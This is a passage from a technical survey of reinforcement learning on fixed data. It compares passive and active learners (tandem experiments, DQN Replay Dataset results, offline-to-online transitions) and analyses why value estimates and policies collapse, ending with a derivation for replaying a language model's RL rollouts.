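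*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example of how learning can fail under a fixed policy. The state drifts at random, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, neither of which affects the next state. The learner tries to minimise future costs, which it estimates with a single weight. For some features and costs, no weight satisfies the fixed-point equation. For others, two weights satisfy it, but from a bad starting point the estimated costs fall toward minus infinity, which is the cost version of runaway overestimation. Missing actions can't explain the failure, because the agent has unlimited data on both. With the adaptive softmax policy, the weight stays bounded in the same problems.

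Bounded estimates can still be wrong. Mehta and Meyn also built a problem with two states and two actions in which the features can represent the true values exactly. Under the adaptive policy, Q-learning has two stable solutions, and only one of them is correct. They ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point chosen so that about half the runs would end at each solution. Uniformly random behaviour works better in this problem because it leaves only the correct solution. Letting the behaviour follow the weights therefore protects against divergence, but it can also keep the agent in a bad policy, because the data collected under that policy seem to support it.

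### When trying an action doesn't correct its value

The corrective loop works best when the outcome of an action is an observed reward. In the two-action example, action 2 ended the episode, so its target was only the observed reward. Most targets also include an estimate of future rewards, and if that estimate is wrong, trying the action again repeats the error.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this loop corrective feedback and shows that Q-learning can lack it even while the agent collects its own data. Its example is a binary tree with seven states. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and receives a reward at one of the four leaves, where the episode ends. If it chooses at random, a third of all updates happen at the root and only a twelfth at each leaf, but only the leaves have correct targets from the start. The network also treats several states as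 similar, so an update toward a bad target near the root can spoil a correct value at a leaf. Updating the leaves first and working upward avoids most of this, but the agent's own data leads to the most updates at the root and the fewest at each leaf.

The example extends to a lower bound for problems with 2ᴴ states, where H grows with the depth of the tree. Even with features that represent the optimal values almost perfectly, Q-learning can need a number of rounds proportional to γ⁻ᴴ, if it converges at all. This is true whether it trains on data from the current policy or on a buffer that mixes data from all past policies. The bound depends heavily on the discount factor γ. For H = 100, γ⁻ᴴ is about 38,000 at γ = 0.9 but only 2.7 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is weak for long-horizon tasks with moderate depth.

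Experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to such trees. Kumar, Gupta and Levine trained small networks on problems whose true values they could compute. They gave the learner every possible transition and changed only how often each one counted, which rules out missing data as a cause. Learning sometimes settled far from the correct values when the frequencies came from the current policy. This happened less often when they came from a replay buffer, but the error still jumped at times, even when the policy was already close to optimal. For long stretches of one run, the error increased in the states that the policy visited most. When the learner instead received true values as its targets, visits reduced the error until learning had converged.

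The DisCor algorithm estimates how wrong each target is likely to be and gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. On a benchmark of ten robot manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than SAC's. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that the lack of corrective feedback may be worse in offline learning, which has no control over the data distribution. Reweighting a fixed buffer can change the order in which the learner corrects its values, but it can't add transitions that the buffer lacks.

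### Many updates per new transition

The settings between a growing buffer and a frozen one differ in how many updates the learner makes for each new transition. DQN makes one update for every four transitions, and SAC normally makes one for every transition. More updates per transition get more learning out of data that is hard to collect, but they also give the errors more time to grow before new data can correct them.

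In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let SAC collect 100 transitions on a simulated four-legged robot, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. That is 1,000 updates per transition, or 4,000 times DQN's ratio. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions. They attributed the failure to overfitting on early experience, which they called primacy bias.

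In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A freshly initialised agent with the same settings started with the first agent's buffer and quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough to learn from, so the problem must have been in the first agent's networks. But the new agent also kept collecting its own transitions, so the experiment doesn't show that the buffer alone would have been enough.

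Nikishin and colleagues proposed reinitialising some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Resetting SAC every 200,000 steps raised its typical score on a set of robot tasks from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer at the same time greatly reduced performance. Resets help because they discard the network's inflated estimates but keep the data that contradicts them.

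Hussing and colleagues repeated the 100-transition test on a finger-spinning task and blamed diverging values rather than overfitting. The values usually came down once the agent resumed collecting data, but recovery took longer the more updates it had made before the new data arrived, as in the two-action example with rare samples of action 2. In some runs the values fell from very high to very low, the network's internal features became nearly redundant, and the agent sometimes stayed stuck. This might explain the permanent failures that Nikishin and colleagues saw. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length, the values no longer diverged and the agent started learning as soon as it received new data. Divergence looks like the better explanation for the finger task, though we can't tell from one simple task what happened on the four-legged robot.

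Voelcker and colleagues directly measured how well a critic generalises to the actions its policy would take. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, using two critics and a network design that prevents the worst divergence, and set aside 5% of the transitions for testing. To test the critic on the policy's own actions, they reset the simulator to the held-out states, let the current policy choose an action, and recorded what happened. The critic's error was higher on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and higher again on the policy's own actions. Ordinary overfitting can explain only the first gap, since the held-out transitions come from the same distribution as the training data. Overestimation also increased when they raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 and 16. Continuing to collect new data prevented complete divergence, but severe overestimates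 from early in training took a long time to fade.

They then trained a model of the environment and used it to predict the outcomes of the current policy's actions in stored states. Replacing 5% of each training batch with these predictions was enough to stabilise learning at eight updates per step. Adding synthetic data that resembled the existing buffer did not stabilise it. Training the critic seems to require data on the actions that its targets use, though a small amount seems to suffice, even if it comes from an imperfect model.

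### Moving from a fixed dataset to interaction

An agent trained offline often gets much worse when it first starts to act, even though fresh data can correct its critic's errors. The correction process explains part of this drop, because the agent has to take an overestimated action before it can learn that the action is bad. *SMAC* adds that in regions the dataset covers poorly, the critic's errors tend to affect the actor before new data can correct them.

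It also matters whether training keeps using the old data. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) pretrained agents with CQL, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the dataset, and then let them interact with simulated robot tasks. When training batches contained only new transitions, the success rate often fell sharply at the start. Mixing in the offline data made the switch to online training more stable. The main exception was a door-opening task in which the pretrained agent rarely succeeded, so its success rate had little room to fall.

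Cho and colleagues' results suggest that a new buffer that is too small at first, as in the experiments with many updates on a few transitions, does not fully explain the drop in performance. Letting the pretrained policy collect data before any updates began did not reliably prevent the drop, and neither did varying the number of updates per step. A penalty that kept the critic close to its pretrained version slowed the critic's changes as intended, but performance still collapsed.

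Holding the actor near the pretrained policy and relaxing this constraint gradually worked better. This limits how far the agent can move into regions where its critic is unreliable while new data accumulate close to its current behaviour. In all four tasks of a controlled comparison, agents without CQL's full penalty during interaction ended up at least as good as those that kept it, and sometimes better.

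Keeping the old data doesn't always prevent the drop either. In the *SMAC* experiments, half of every batch came from the offline dataset, and agents from earlier offline methods still lost performance on several tasks. Enlarging the dataset didn't help, even when it was big enough to learn an optimal policy from. *SMAC* proposes that the weights found offline and the better weights found later lie on separate performance peaks, with poor policies in between. To check this, it evaluated policies along the straight line between the two sets of weights. On the kitchen and door-opening tasks, performance dipped along the line for every earlier method. On a hopping robot, it rose steadily for three of four methods, and those three also had no initial drop. Training doesn't follow a straight line, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it suggests a cause other than missing data. The update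 rule changes when interaction begins, and the new rule may have to undo part of what the agent learned under the old one.

The best mixture of old and new data probably changes during training. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and Park, 2026) replaces a fixed mixture with weights that depend on how likely the current policy is to take the recorded actions. The method averages this likelihood over each trajectory so that a few transitions don't dominate. Old data that still match the policy stay in use, and the rest gradually lose influence. Added to three existing algorithms, the method reduced the early drop in performance and improved the final results. However, the weights depend only on how likely the actions are, so they can be high for trajectories through states that the current policy no longer visits.

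## Experiments with frozen buffers and passive learners

If fresh data helped only by adding information, a second learner given the same data should do equally well. Experiments since 2019 have tested this by training a passive learner on data collected by another agent. The passive learner usually ends up much worse, but in some experiments with very large and varied datasets it does not.

### Three tests with DDPG on Hopper

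Fujimoto and colleagues ran three tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. In each test, one DDPG agent collected a million transitions. A second, passive DDPG agent started from random weights and learned from those transitions without acting.

In the "final buffer" test, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with heavy exploration noise (a scale of 0.5) and stored every transition, so the data would cover many states and actions. In the "concurrent" test, the collecting agent and the passive learner trained at the same time from the same growing buffer, with a more usual noise scale of 0.1. In the "imitation" test, the data came from experts, the best five of 15 fully trained agents.

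Fujimoto and colleagues ran each test five times. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the passive agent's average return over ten episodes without noise. They also checked its value estimates by running its current policy from 100 stored state-action pairs and recording the returns.

| Test | Passive agent's return | Passive agent's value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Well below the collecting agent's | Highly unstable |
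| Concurrent | Far below the collecting agent's in every run | Diverged, while the collecting agent's stayed stable |
| Imitation | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

In the imitation test, as with SAC on expert data, the passive agent soon chose overestimated actions that the expert never took.

The concurrent result is more surprising, because the same data were good enough for the collecting agent to learn from. Both agents used the same algorithm and buffer and differed mainly in their initial weights. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that this difference was enough for extrapolation error to ruin the passive agent's performance. The collecting agent tried the actions it overestimated, but the passive agent may have overestimated different ones.

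### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the concurrent test into a more controlled design. They named it after the tandem bicycle, where both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. The design also follows a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed normal vision.

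In the tandem experiment, an active and a passive agent start with different random weights. The active agent plays the game and stores its experience in a replay buffer. At every update, both agents train on the same minibatch from that buffer. The passive agent acts only in evaluation episodes, and data from those episodes are never used for training. Both agents therefore train on the same changing data, from the active agent's early exploration to its later, improved play.

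Ostrovski and colleagues ran Double DQN on 57 Atari games, three times per game. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent, which they called the tandem effect. The effect also appeared on simple control tasks, on a set of miniature Atari games, and with R2D2, a larger agent that trains on data from many copies of a game at once.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their estimates for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, their greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the 57 games. Two policies choosing at random among four actions would disagree about as often. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, because in many Atari states several actions lead to much the same result. The clearest example is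 Pong, which has only three actions and where a wrong one often has no lasting effect. The passive agent did comparatively well in that game.

The passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, and the overestimation grew as training went on. This can't account for most of the failures, but a much smaller error can change a greedy choice. If the best action is worth 10.0 and a rarely recorded one is worth 9.8, overestimating the second by 0.3 makes the agent choose it. The active agent would soon correct this error, while the passive agent repeats it in every evaluation.

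### Freezing a trained agent's policy or buffer

The passive agent in a tandem experiment has to learn the game from scratch. Ostrovski and colleagues designed a second version, the forked tandem, to test whether a passive agent can at least keep a skill it already has. They trained one agent normally for part of the run, then copied its weights to a passive agent, which continued training on data from the original.

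In one test, researchers froze the original agent's policy and let it keep playing. A copy of the agent, which started with the same good policy, trained on the endless stream of new transitions. The copy's performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The collapse probably happens because a good policy so rarely takes any action but the greedy one. If an agent with 18 actions takes a random one 1% of the time, each non-greedy action appears in about one of every 1,800 visits to a state. Training mostly adjusts the greedy action's value, which also shifts the values of the other actions. If one of them drifts above the greedy action's value, the copy switches to that action, but the frozen policy keeps supplying the same kind of data.

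Another test used a frozen replay buffer containing the latest million transitions. The copy's performance collapsed here too, but more slowly, even though it had a fixed set of transitions instead of an endless supply. The buffer had the advantage of containing data from many slightly different policies, because the original agent was still learning while it filled the buffer. These policies preferred different actions in some states.

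A third test combined many policies with unlimited data. The original agent trained for a million steps while the copy learned from its data. The original agent then returned to the weights it had at the fork and trained again, repeating this cycle until the end of the run. The copy did better than with a frozen policy, but not clearly better than with a frozen buffer. More data of the same kind didn't seem to help much once the data came from several policies.

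These tests show that the explanation Fujimoto and colleagues gave for the concurrent test is at best incomplete. The copy and the original had identical weights at the fork, so training had no initial difference to amplify. Regression on recorded returns, without bootstrapping, led to a similar collapse.

### Exploration, buffer size and extra updates

Ostrovski and colleagues varied the data and the training on four games: Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

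The more random actions the active agent took, the closer the passive agent came to matching its score. But random actions also lower the active agent's score in games that need precise control, and a lower score is easier to match. The forked tandem avoids this problem because the researchers changed the rate of random actions only after the fork, so every copy started with the same skill. The copies kept more of that skill when the frozen policy acted more randomly.

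Randomness in the environment, unlike random actions, left the gap between the two agents about the same. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. The results vary more, but the agent chooses the same actions as before, so the data don't show what other choices would do. The unchanged gap suggests that random actions help by covering more choices.

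Giving the passive agent a larger buffer helped only a little. It could then sample older transitions as well, while the active agent continued to use the latest million. The passive agent usually fell behind the active one later than before, but still ended up well behind.

The passive agent performed worse when it made more updates for each minibatch the active agent trained on, which suggests that it didn't simply need longer to learn from unfamiliar data. Performance also fell in online agents that made many updates per new transition. Changing the optimiser from RMSProp, which DQN originally used, to Adam improved both the active and passive agents but left the relative gap between them about the same.

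The most effective change was to give the passive agent some data of its own. Both agents played the game and filled separate buffers, and the passive agent trained on minibatches that mixed transitions from the two. Most of the performance gap between the agents disappeared when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data was its own, and the gap closed completely when half was.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". The best evidence against such a broad claim had appeared a year earlier.

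### Offline agents that beat their data

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) argued that standard algorithms can learn well offline if the dataset is large and varied enough. They trained DQN on 60 Atari games and saved every transition, from the agent's first poor attempts to the final policy's play. Each run lasted 200 million frames, and the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, which gave 50 million transitions. Five runs per game produced 300 datasets, together known as the DQN Replay Dataset.

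They then trained new agents on the stored transitions alone, without any penalty for straying from the recorded actions. One of the algorithms, QR-DQN, estimates the distribution of possible returns for each action as 200 quantiles and ranks actions by the average of those quantiles. Another, REM (random ensemble mixture), which the paper introduced, makes 200 separate estimates of each action's value. For every minibatch, it draws new random weights and trains the weighted average of the estimates toward a target that uses the same weights.

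The table gives median scores over the 60 games, scaled so that fully trained online DQN scores 100% and a random player 0%, except in two games where DQN did worse than random play. Update counts are relative to the online agent's.

| Offline agent | Score, same number of updates | Score, five times as many | Games above online DQN, five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with RMSProp | 74.4% | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
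| DQN with Adam | 104.6% | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 103.7% | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

Offline REM also slightly exceeded the 119% scored by C51, a stronger algorithm than DQN that collected its own data. The offline agents did this with data from a weaker player, so they clearly learned to do more than imitate it. Imitating the recorded actions worked poorly on this dataset because many of them came from unskilled policies.

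But the 100% mark is the score of online DQN with RMSProp, so the comparison favors three of the four offline agents. Only the row for DQN with RMSProp compares the same algorithm online and offline. With the same number of updates, the offline version reached 74.4% and beat the online version in just 10 games. The tandem effect thus seems to persist in a weaker form even with 50 million transitions. The higher score of offline DQN with Adam doesn't show that Adam removes the effect, since Ostrovski and colleagues found that Adam helps an online agent too.

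### How Agarwal and colleagues chose checkpoints

The way the study selected scores also favours the offline agents. Agarwal and colleagues tested the current policy on the game after every training round and reported each agent's best score from any point in training. They did the same for online agents, but the offline agents tended to deteriorate after a certain number of updates, and reporting the best score hides that decline.

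Agarwal and colleagues described the deterioration as overfitting and acknowledged that a truly offline method would need a way to decide when to stop training without testing its policy in the game. A hospital, for example, can't choose the best of 1,000 checkpoints by testing each treatment policy on patients.

Selecting each agent's best checkpoint also makes the effect of longer training hard to interpret. An agent's best score so far can't fall as training continues, so the gains from five times as many updates don't contradict the tandem result, where extra updates did harm. QR-DQN gained only 4 percentage points from the longer training. REM gained 20, which is more than one would expect from having more checkpoints to choose from.

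### Smaller and weaker versions of the dataset

Agarwal and colleagues tested how dataset size affects QR-DQN and REM on five games. They kept a random share of the recorded trajectories, which preserved the mixture of early and late policies. With 10% of the data, or 5 million transitions, both algorithms roughly matched online DQN in most of the games. With 1%, or 500,000 transitions, performance dropped drastically and the training loss diverged.

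Yue and colleagues also saw values diverge with 1% of the data, which they attributed partly to broken-up trajectories. Agarwal and colleagues kept whole trajectories, so broken-up trajectories can't explain the divergence in their test. Heavy reuse of the data might contribute. With five times the usual number of updates, each transition in the 1% sample was used about 4,000 times on average, compared with 40 times in the full dataset.

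"An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning" also trained agents on only the first 20 million frames, collected while the DQN was still playing badly. This subset is the same size as the random 10% sample of the full dataset but contains no skilled play. Offline QR-DQN and REM still beat the best policy in the subset in most of the 60 games, so an offline agent can outperform the policies that collected its data even when none of them played well.

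Neither test reduced the variety of policies while keeping the amount of data fixed. The early frames came from a rapidly changing agent, and a random sample of trajectories still contained data from the whole run.

### An Atari benchmark with one policy

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) ran something close to the missing test in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They were responding to an earlier version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues. They used data from one fixed policy because companies and other real users often run a single policy for long periods.

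"Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" trained DQN on nine Atari games for 10 million steps, then froze the partly trained policy. This policy collected 10 million new transitions, acting randomly 20% of the time in 80% of episodes and almost never in the rest. Standard DQN, QR-DQN and REM then trained on these transitions with four times as many updates as the online agent had made.

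All three algorithms did poorly. QR-DQN was the best of them, but it generally scored below the policy that had collected the data, even though that policy took some random actions. Falls in performance coincided with diverging value estimates, and the algorithms with the best scores had stable estimates. An offline method that restricts the learner to actions likely under the data did much better, but in most games it only matched the data-collecting policy with its random actions removed.

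### Why the results differ

The Atari experiments become easier to compare when one sets the amount of data beside the number of policies that produced them.

| Data | Policies that produced them | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forked tandem, frozen policy | One | Unlimited | Rapid collapse |
| Forked tandem, frozen buffer | A short stretch of one training run | 1 million | Slower collapse |
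| Single-policy benchmark | One | 10 million | Usually worse than the noisy policy |
| DQN Replay Dataset, 1% | A whole training run | 0.5 million | Drastic drop |
| DQN Replay Dataset, 10% | A whole training run | 5 million | About equal to online DQN in most of five games |
| DQN Replay Dataset, all | A whole training run | 50 million | 83–124% of online DQN |

Dataset size alone can't explain the differences, though Ostrovski and colleagues suspected it was the main cause. QR-DQN and REM did well with 5 million transitions from a whole training run but badly with 10 million from one policy. Size still matters, because half a million transitions from a whole run weren't enough.

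Diversity fits the pattern better. A whole training run contains policies that preferred different actions and reached different parts of the game, so the data include the results of many choices in many situations. Adding random actions to one policy is a weaker substitute, because each one is a single departure from the usual path before the same policy resumes. About 16% of the frozen policy's actions in the benchmark were random, assuming its episodes were equally long. The agents that filled the DQN Replay Dataset acted randomly only 1% of the time after a short initial period, and their data worked much better.

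The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different games and slightly different versions of the algorithms, and the benchmark showed whole learning curves while Agarwal and colleagues reported the best checkpoint. Repeated use of the same transitions is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because training used each transition about 32 times in the benchmark and about 400 times in the successful 10% sample.

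Hopper's continuous action space might explain why DDPG failed there even with a varied final buffer. In common situations, an agent that changes during training can try all of an Atari game's few actions, but it can't try every action in a continuous range. However, the benchmark shows that learning can fail even with few actions. Agarwal and colleagues also found that it can succeed with continuous actions when they recreated the final-buffer test on three simulated robots. They trained both DDPG and TD3 on the data. DDPG again did poorly, but TD3, which has two critics, clearly beat the dataset's average return.

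That average is easy to beat, since it includes episodes from early in training and the effect of heavy noise. Still, TD3's result suggests that the original final-buffer failure was due as much to DDPG as to offline learning. It doesn't show that a better algorithm and a varied buffer are always enough. In the *D4RL* results, offline SAC scored far below imitation on HalfCheetah data from the buffer of a partly trained agent, even though, like TD3, it had two critics.

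The optimiser matters, since Agarwal and colleagues raised offline DQN's score from 83.4% to 111.9% by replacing RMSProp with Adam. But every algorithm in the single-policy benchmark used Adam, and so did DDPG on Hopper. Adam can improve an offline agent's score without making up for narrow data. Choosing between DQN and QR-DQN seems to have a similarly limited effect. When Ostrovski and colleagues used QR-DQN as the passive learner beside an active Double DQN, it did much better in some games and worse in others.

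### Tests from 2025

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the passive-learning tests on 31 tasks with DreamerV3. This agent learns a world model that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on the predicted experience. It can simulate any action in the model, but the model's predictions are also unreliable for situations that the data don't cover.

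One experiment compared an active agent with two agents that learned from its data: a tandem agent and a passive agent that had the active agent's complete buffer from the start. Both usually did worse than the active agent. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first because its buffer already contained successful episodes, but on some tasks its performance later became erratic or fell.

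In a maze task, only the active agent reached the goal. The median location along its final path had 650 recorded visits in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The passive and tandem agents had wandered into areas where the model had little data, made bad predictions there and then chose more bad actions. When the tandem agent received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, it still did worse on some tasks, so errors in the model explain only part of the gap.

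Chen and colleagues also found that training on only the second half of the active agent's buffer, which contained its more skilled behaviour, gave worse results than training on all of it. Data from an agent that sought out situations its model couldn't predict removed most of the disadvantage of passive learning. On hard tasks, however, this data contained too little useful behaviour, and every agent scored much lower than with data from an agent pursuing the task. Combining the two aims worked better on a task where a four-legged robot had to run, though the best balance varied between tasks.

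Some offline methods do best on data without skilled behaviour. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained offline methods to schedule jobs on machines. Its own method had an average error of 10.7% after training on random schedules and 13.1% after training on better schedules from a genetic algorithm. Two other offline methods also did best with random data, while plain imitation did best with the genetic algorithm's schedules. Random data may work well here because even random choices produce complete schedules.

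Self-generated data also helped in the DreamerV3 tests. When Chen and colleagues let the passive agent collect 10% of its data itself, it largely caught up with the active agent. They then tried collecting data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, they compared the world model's error in four test episodes with its error on stored trajectories, and the agent collected 2,000 new transitions if the test error was more than 1.35 times as high. This gave similar performance with an average of 5.7% self-generated data. The total amount of interaction was higher, because that figure leaves out the test episodes.

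## Failures that occur without bootstrapping

Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still played badly, which suggests that bootstrapping is not the root cause of offline failure. Language models can also collapse when they train on stored answers, even with algorithms that never estimate future rewards.

### Giving the passive agent better targets

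In the tandem experiment, each Double DQN agent normally computes its own targets. Its main network chooses the next action, and a delayed copy of that network evaluates the action. To compute the passive agent's targets, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced one or both of its networks with the active agent's.

| Chooses the next action | Evaluates it | Passive agent's values, compared with the active agent's |
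|---|---|---|
| Passive agent | Passive agent | Too high |
| Passive agent | Active agent | Almost no overestimation |
| Active agent | Passive agent | Too low |
| Active agent | Active agent | Almost no overestimation |

With both networks replaced, the two agents trained on identical targets and differed only in their initial weights. Even so, the performance gap shrank only slightly, and the passive agent learned well only in the easiest games, such as Pong. In this experiment, bootstrapping amplified the passive agent's errors but didn't cause them.

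Good targets aren't enough because they exist only for recorded actions. In the earlier example with one recorded and one unrecorded action, suppose every recorded return for action 1 is 10 and action 2 is worth 0. Both estimates start at 0, and training raises Q₂ by κ = 1.02 for each unit it adds to Q₁. Regression on the returns brings Q₁ to 10, which is correct, and Q₂ to 10.2. The loss is then zero, so training stops. The greedy policy takes the worthless action every time, even though neither estimate has diverged and 10.2 looks like a plausible return. With κ = 0.98, Q₂ would have ended at 9.8 and the policy would have chosen action 1.

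### Evaluating a good policy from its own data

In the forked tandem experiment, the performance of a copy of a good agent collapsed when it was trained with Q-learning, even on data from the original agent's frozen policy. To test whether the maximum in the Q-learning target caused the collapse, Ostrovski and colleagues instead trained the copy to estimate the frozen policy's values, which is an easier task.

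The experiments used two methods, SARSA and regression on the observed returns. SARSA still bootstraps, but its targets never use the value of an action that the frozen policy didn't take. Regression doesn't bootstrap at all. With exact values, either method would be safe, because acting greedily on a policy's true action values always gives a policy at least as good as the original.

Performance with both methods collapsed as badly as before. The regression's average error on the recorded returns fell as it should, but the copy's estimates for rarely taken actions were inaccurate and sometimes too high, and acting greedily on them ruined the policy.

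When Ostrovski and colleagues started the regression from random weights instead of the trained agent's weights, the network fitted the returns just as well, but its policy never did better than random play. This suggests that the earlier failure did not happen because the trained agent's weights were too specialised for playing the game to be a good starting point for estimating returns.

The data in these tests were on-policy in the usual sense, because they came from the policy whose values the copy was estimating. For control, the learner also needs data on the actions its new greedy policy will take, but it can't determine those actions until it has estimated the values.

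### How the network generalises

If errors on rare actions cause the failure, the passive agent should improve when it gets targets for those actions. In a further test, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action in each recorded state, including actions the agent hadn't taken. This form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, greatly reduced the performance gap and closed it in some games. Part of the gap remained in other games, so missing targets for rare actions can't be the whole explanation.

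The passive agent also did better as it shared more of the active agent's lower layers and trained only the layers above them. When it trained only the final, linear layer of the five-layer Atari network, it matched the active agent.

This result may arise because training fewer layers leaves the passive network less freedom to generalise in its own way, or because the shared layers keep improving as the active agent interacts with the game. The second explanation does not apply to the forked version, where the shared layers stay fixed after the fork. Training only the final layer still greatly reduced the collapse in that version, but when two or more layers were trained, the collapse was almost as severe as when all five were. Linear learning on features from a good agent therefore seems much safer than training a deep network on the same data.

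The evidence on network size is less clear. Ostrovski and colleagues varied the width and depth of both agents' networks on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. In the main text, they report that the performance gap was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. They suggest that wide networks are less likely to treat different actions alike. But in the appendix they describe both correlations as running in the opposite direction, so this result is weak evidence.

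### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Ostrovski and colleagues' explanation doesn't require errors to grow during training. In a familiar state, the passive network slightly overrates an action that the active agent rarely took. During evaluation, the passive agent takes that action and reaches a state that the data hardly cover. Its estimates are worse there, so its next choice is more likely to be bad and to take it further from the data. Even a low error rate can start this process. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions has about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without one.

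A policy's mistakes affect which states come next, so a low error on the training data is a poor predictor of how it will perform. An image classifier with a 1% error rate would simply be 99% accurate, because the images it sees don't depend on its earlier predictions.

The tandem experiments show that the agents prefer different actions, but don't directly measure whether the passive agent reaches unfamiliar states. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly with DreamerV3, using its world model's prediction error during evaluation as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the situation was. Across many tasks, the passive agents had both lower scores and much larger prediction errors than the active agent.

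This measure has limits, since randomness in the environment also raises the prediction error and an agent can act well despite poor predictions. With the active agent's world model, the tandem agent almost caught up on one hopping task but not on a four-legged robot, so bad predictions aren't the only problem. DreamerV3 also trains a critic, so these tests can't separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of errors in the value estimates.

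### Which failures each account explains

Kumar and colleagues describe bootstrapping error, which begins when the model overestimates an action's value. The maximum selects that action, and backups spread the overestimate to earlier states. Yue and colleagues describe self-excitation, in which training on recorded actions raises the targets faster than the estimates. Both failures require bootstrapping. The table compares these accounts with Ostrovski and colleagues' account.

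| Observation | Bootstrapping error | Self-excitation | Errors on rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates far above any possible return | Explains it | Explains it | Doesn't |
| Values growing without limit when all rewards are zero | Not by itself | Explains it | Doesn't |
| Overestimation disappearing with the active agent's targets | Explains it | Explains it | Doesn't |
| Poor play continuing with those targets | Doesn't | Doesn't | Explains it |
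| Collapse after regression on observed returns | Doesn't | Doesn't | Explains it |

Training the passive agent on the active agent's targets stops both bootstrapping processes, because the passive agent's errors no longer enter its own targets. The passive network can still rank actions wrongly.

Bootstrapping made failures worse in the Atari tests, but it can cause them elsewhere. Few of the Atari games showed strong overestimation, whereas it was extreme when SAC trained on expert HalfCheetah data. An actor that searches a continuous range of actions for the highest value is also more likely to find overestimated values. Regression on returns would prevent the extreme overestimation on HalfCheetah, but it might still produce a bad policy.

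### Replaying a language model's own training

Policy-gradient methods can train a language model without any value estimates. To train a model on mathematics, for example, a program samples several answers to each problem and gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of 0. It then makes answers that scored above the problem's average, called the baseline, more likely and the others less likely. Because the reward covers the whole answer, the method does not need to bootstrap.

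Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every answer a model generated during such training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems, generating 16 answers to each of 256 problems per step. They used MaxRL, an algorithm that gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves.

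The second run started from the same initial model and repeated the updates on the saved answers, with the same rewards, order and settings. With exact arithmetic, it would have been identical to the first. Real runs differ slightly because computers round numbers, so even the order of addition can change a result.

The replayed model at first improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but by step 100 its accuracy had fallen to nearly zero. In a second test, a smaller model was trained on school mathematics problems. Its difference from the original model grew by several orders of magnitude as its performance collapsed.

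Sheng and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which multiplies the contribution of each token (a word or part of a word) by the ratio of its probability under the replayed model to its probability under the original one. They capped the ratio at 2 so that a few rare tokens couldn't dominate the update. With this change, the replayed model kept up with the original on MATH-500 until about step 600, but its accuracy then dropped sharply and recovered only partly.

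### Why the baseline pushes the models apart

For one problem, let π be the original model at some step, π̂ the replayed model, and p the probability that π answers correctly. The expected replay update is

g = w E_π[ (r − p) ∇log π̂(y) ]

Here y is an answer from π, r is its reward, w is the weight the algorithm gives the problem, and ∇log π̂(y) is the change in the replayed model's weights that most quickly makes y more likely. Since r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the term with r averages over correct answers only. If π⁺ is the original model's distribution of correct answers, then

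g = wp ( E_π⁺[∇log π̂(y)] − E_π[∇log π̂(y)] )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ:

KL(π ‖ π̂) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π̂(y) ]

It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The original model π doesn't depend on the replayed model's weights, so the gradient of this divergence is −E_π[∇log π̂(y)], which is the second term of the update. The same reasoning applies to the first term with π⁺ in place of π, so

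g = wp ∇[ −KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂) ]

The first part pulls the replayed model toward the correct answers. The second part comes from the baseline and pushes the replayed model away from the model that generated the data.

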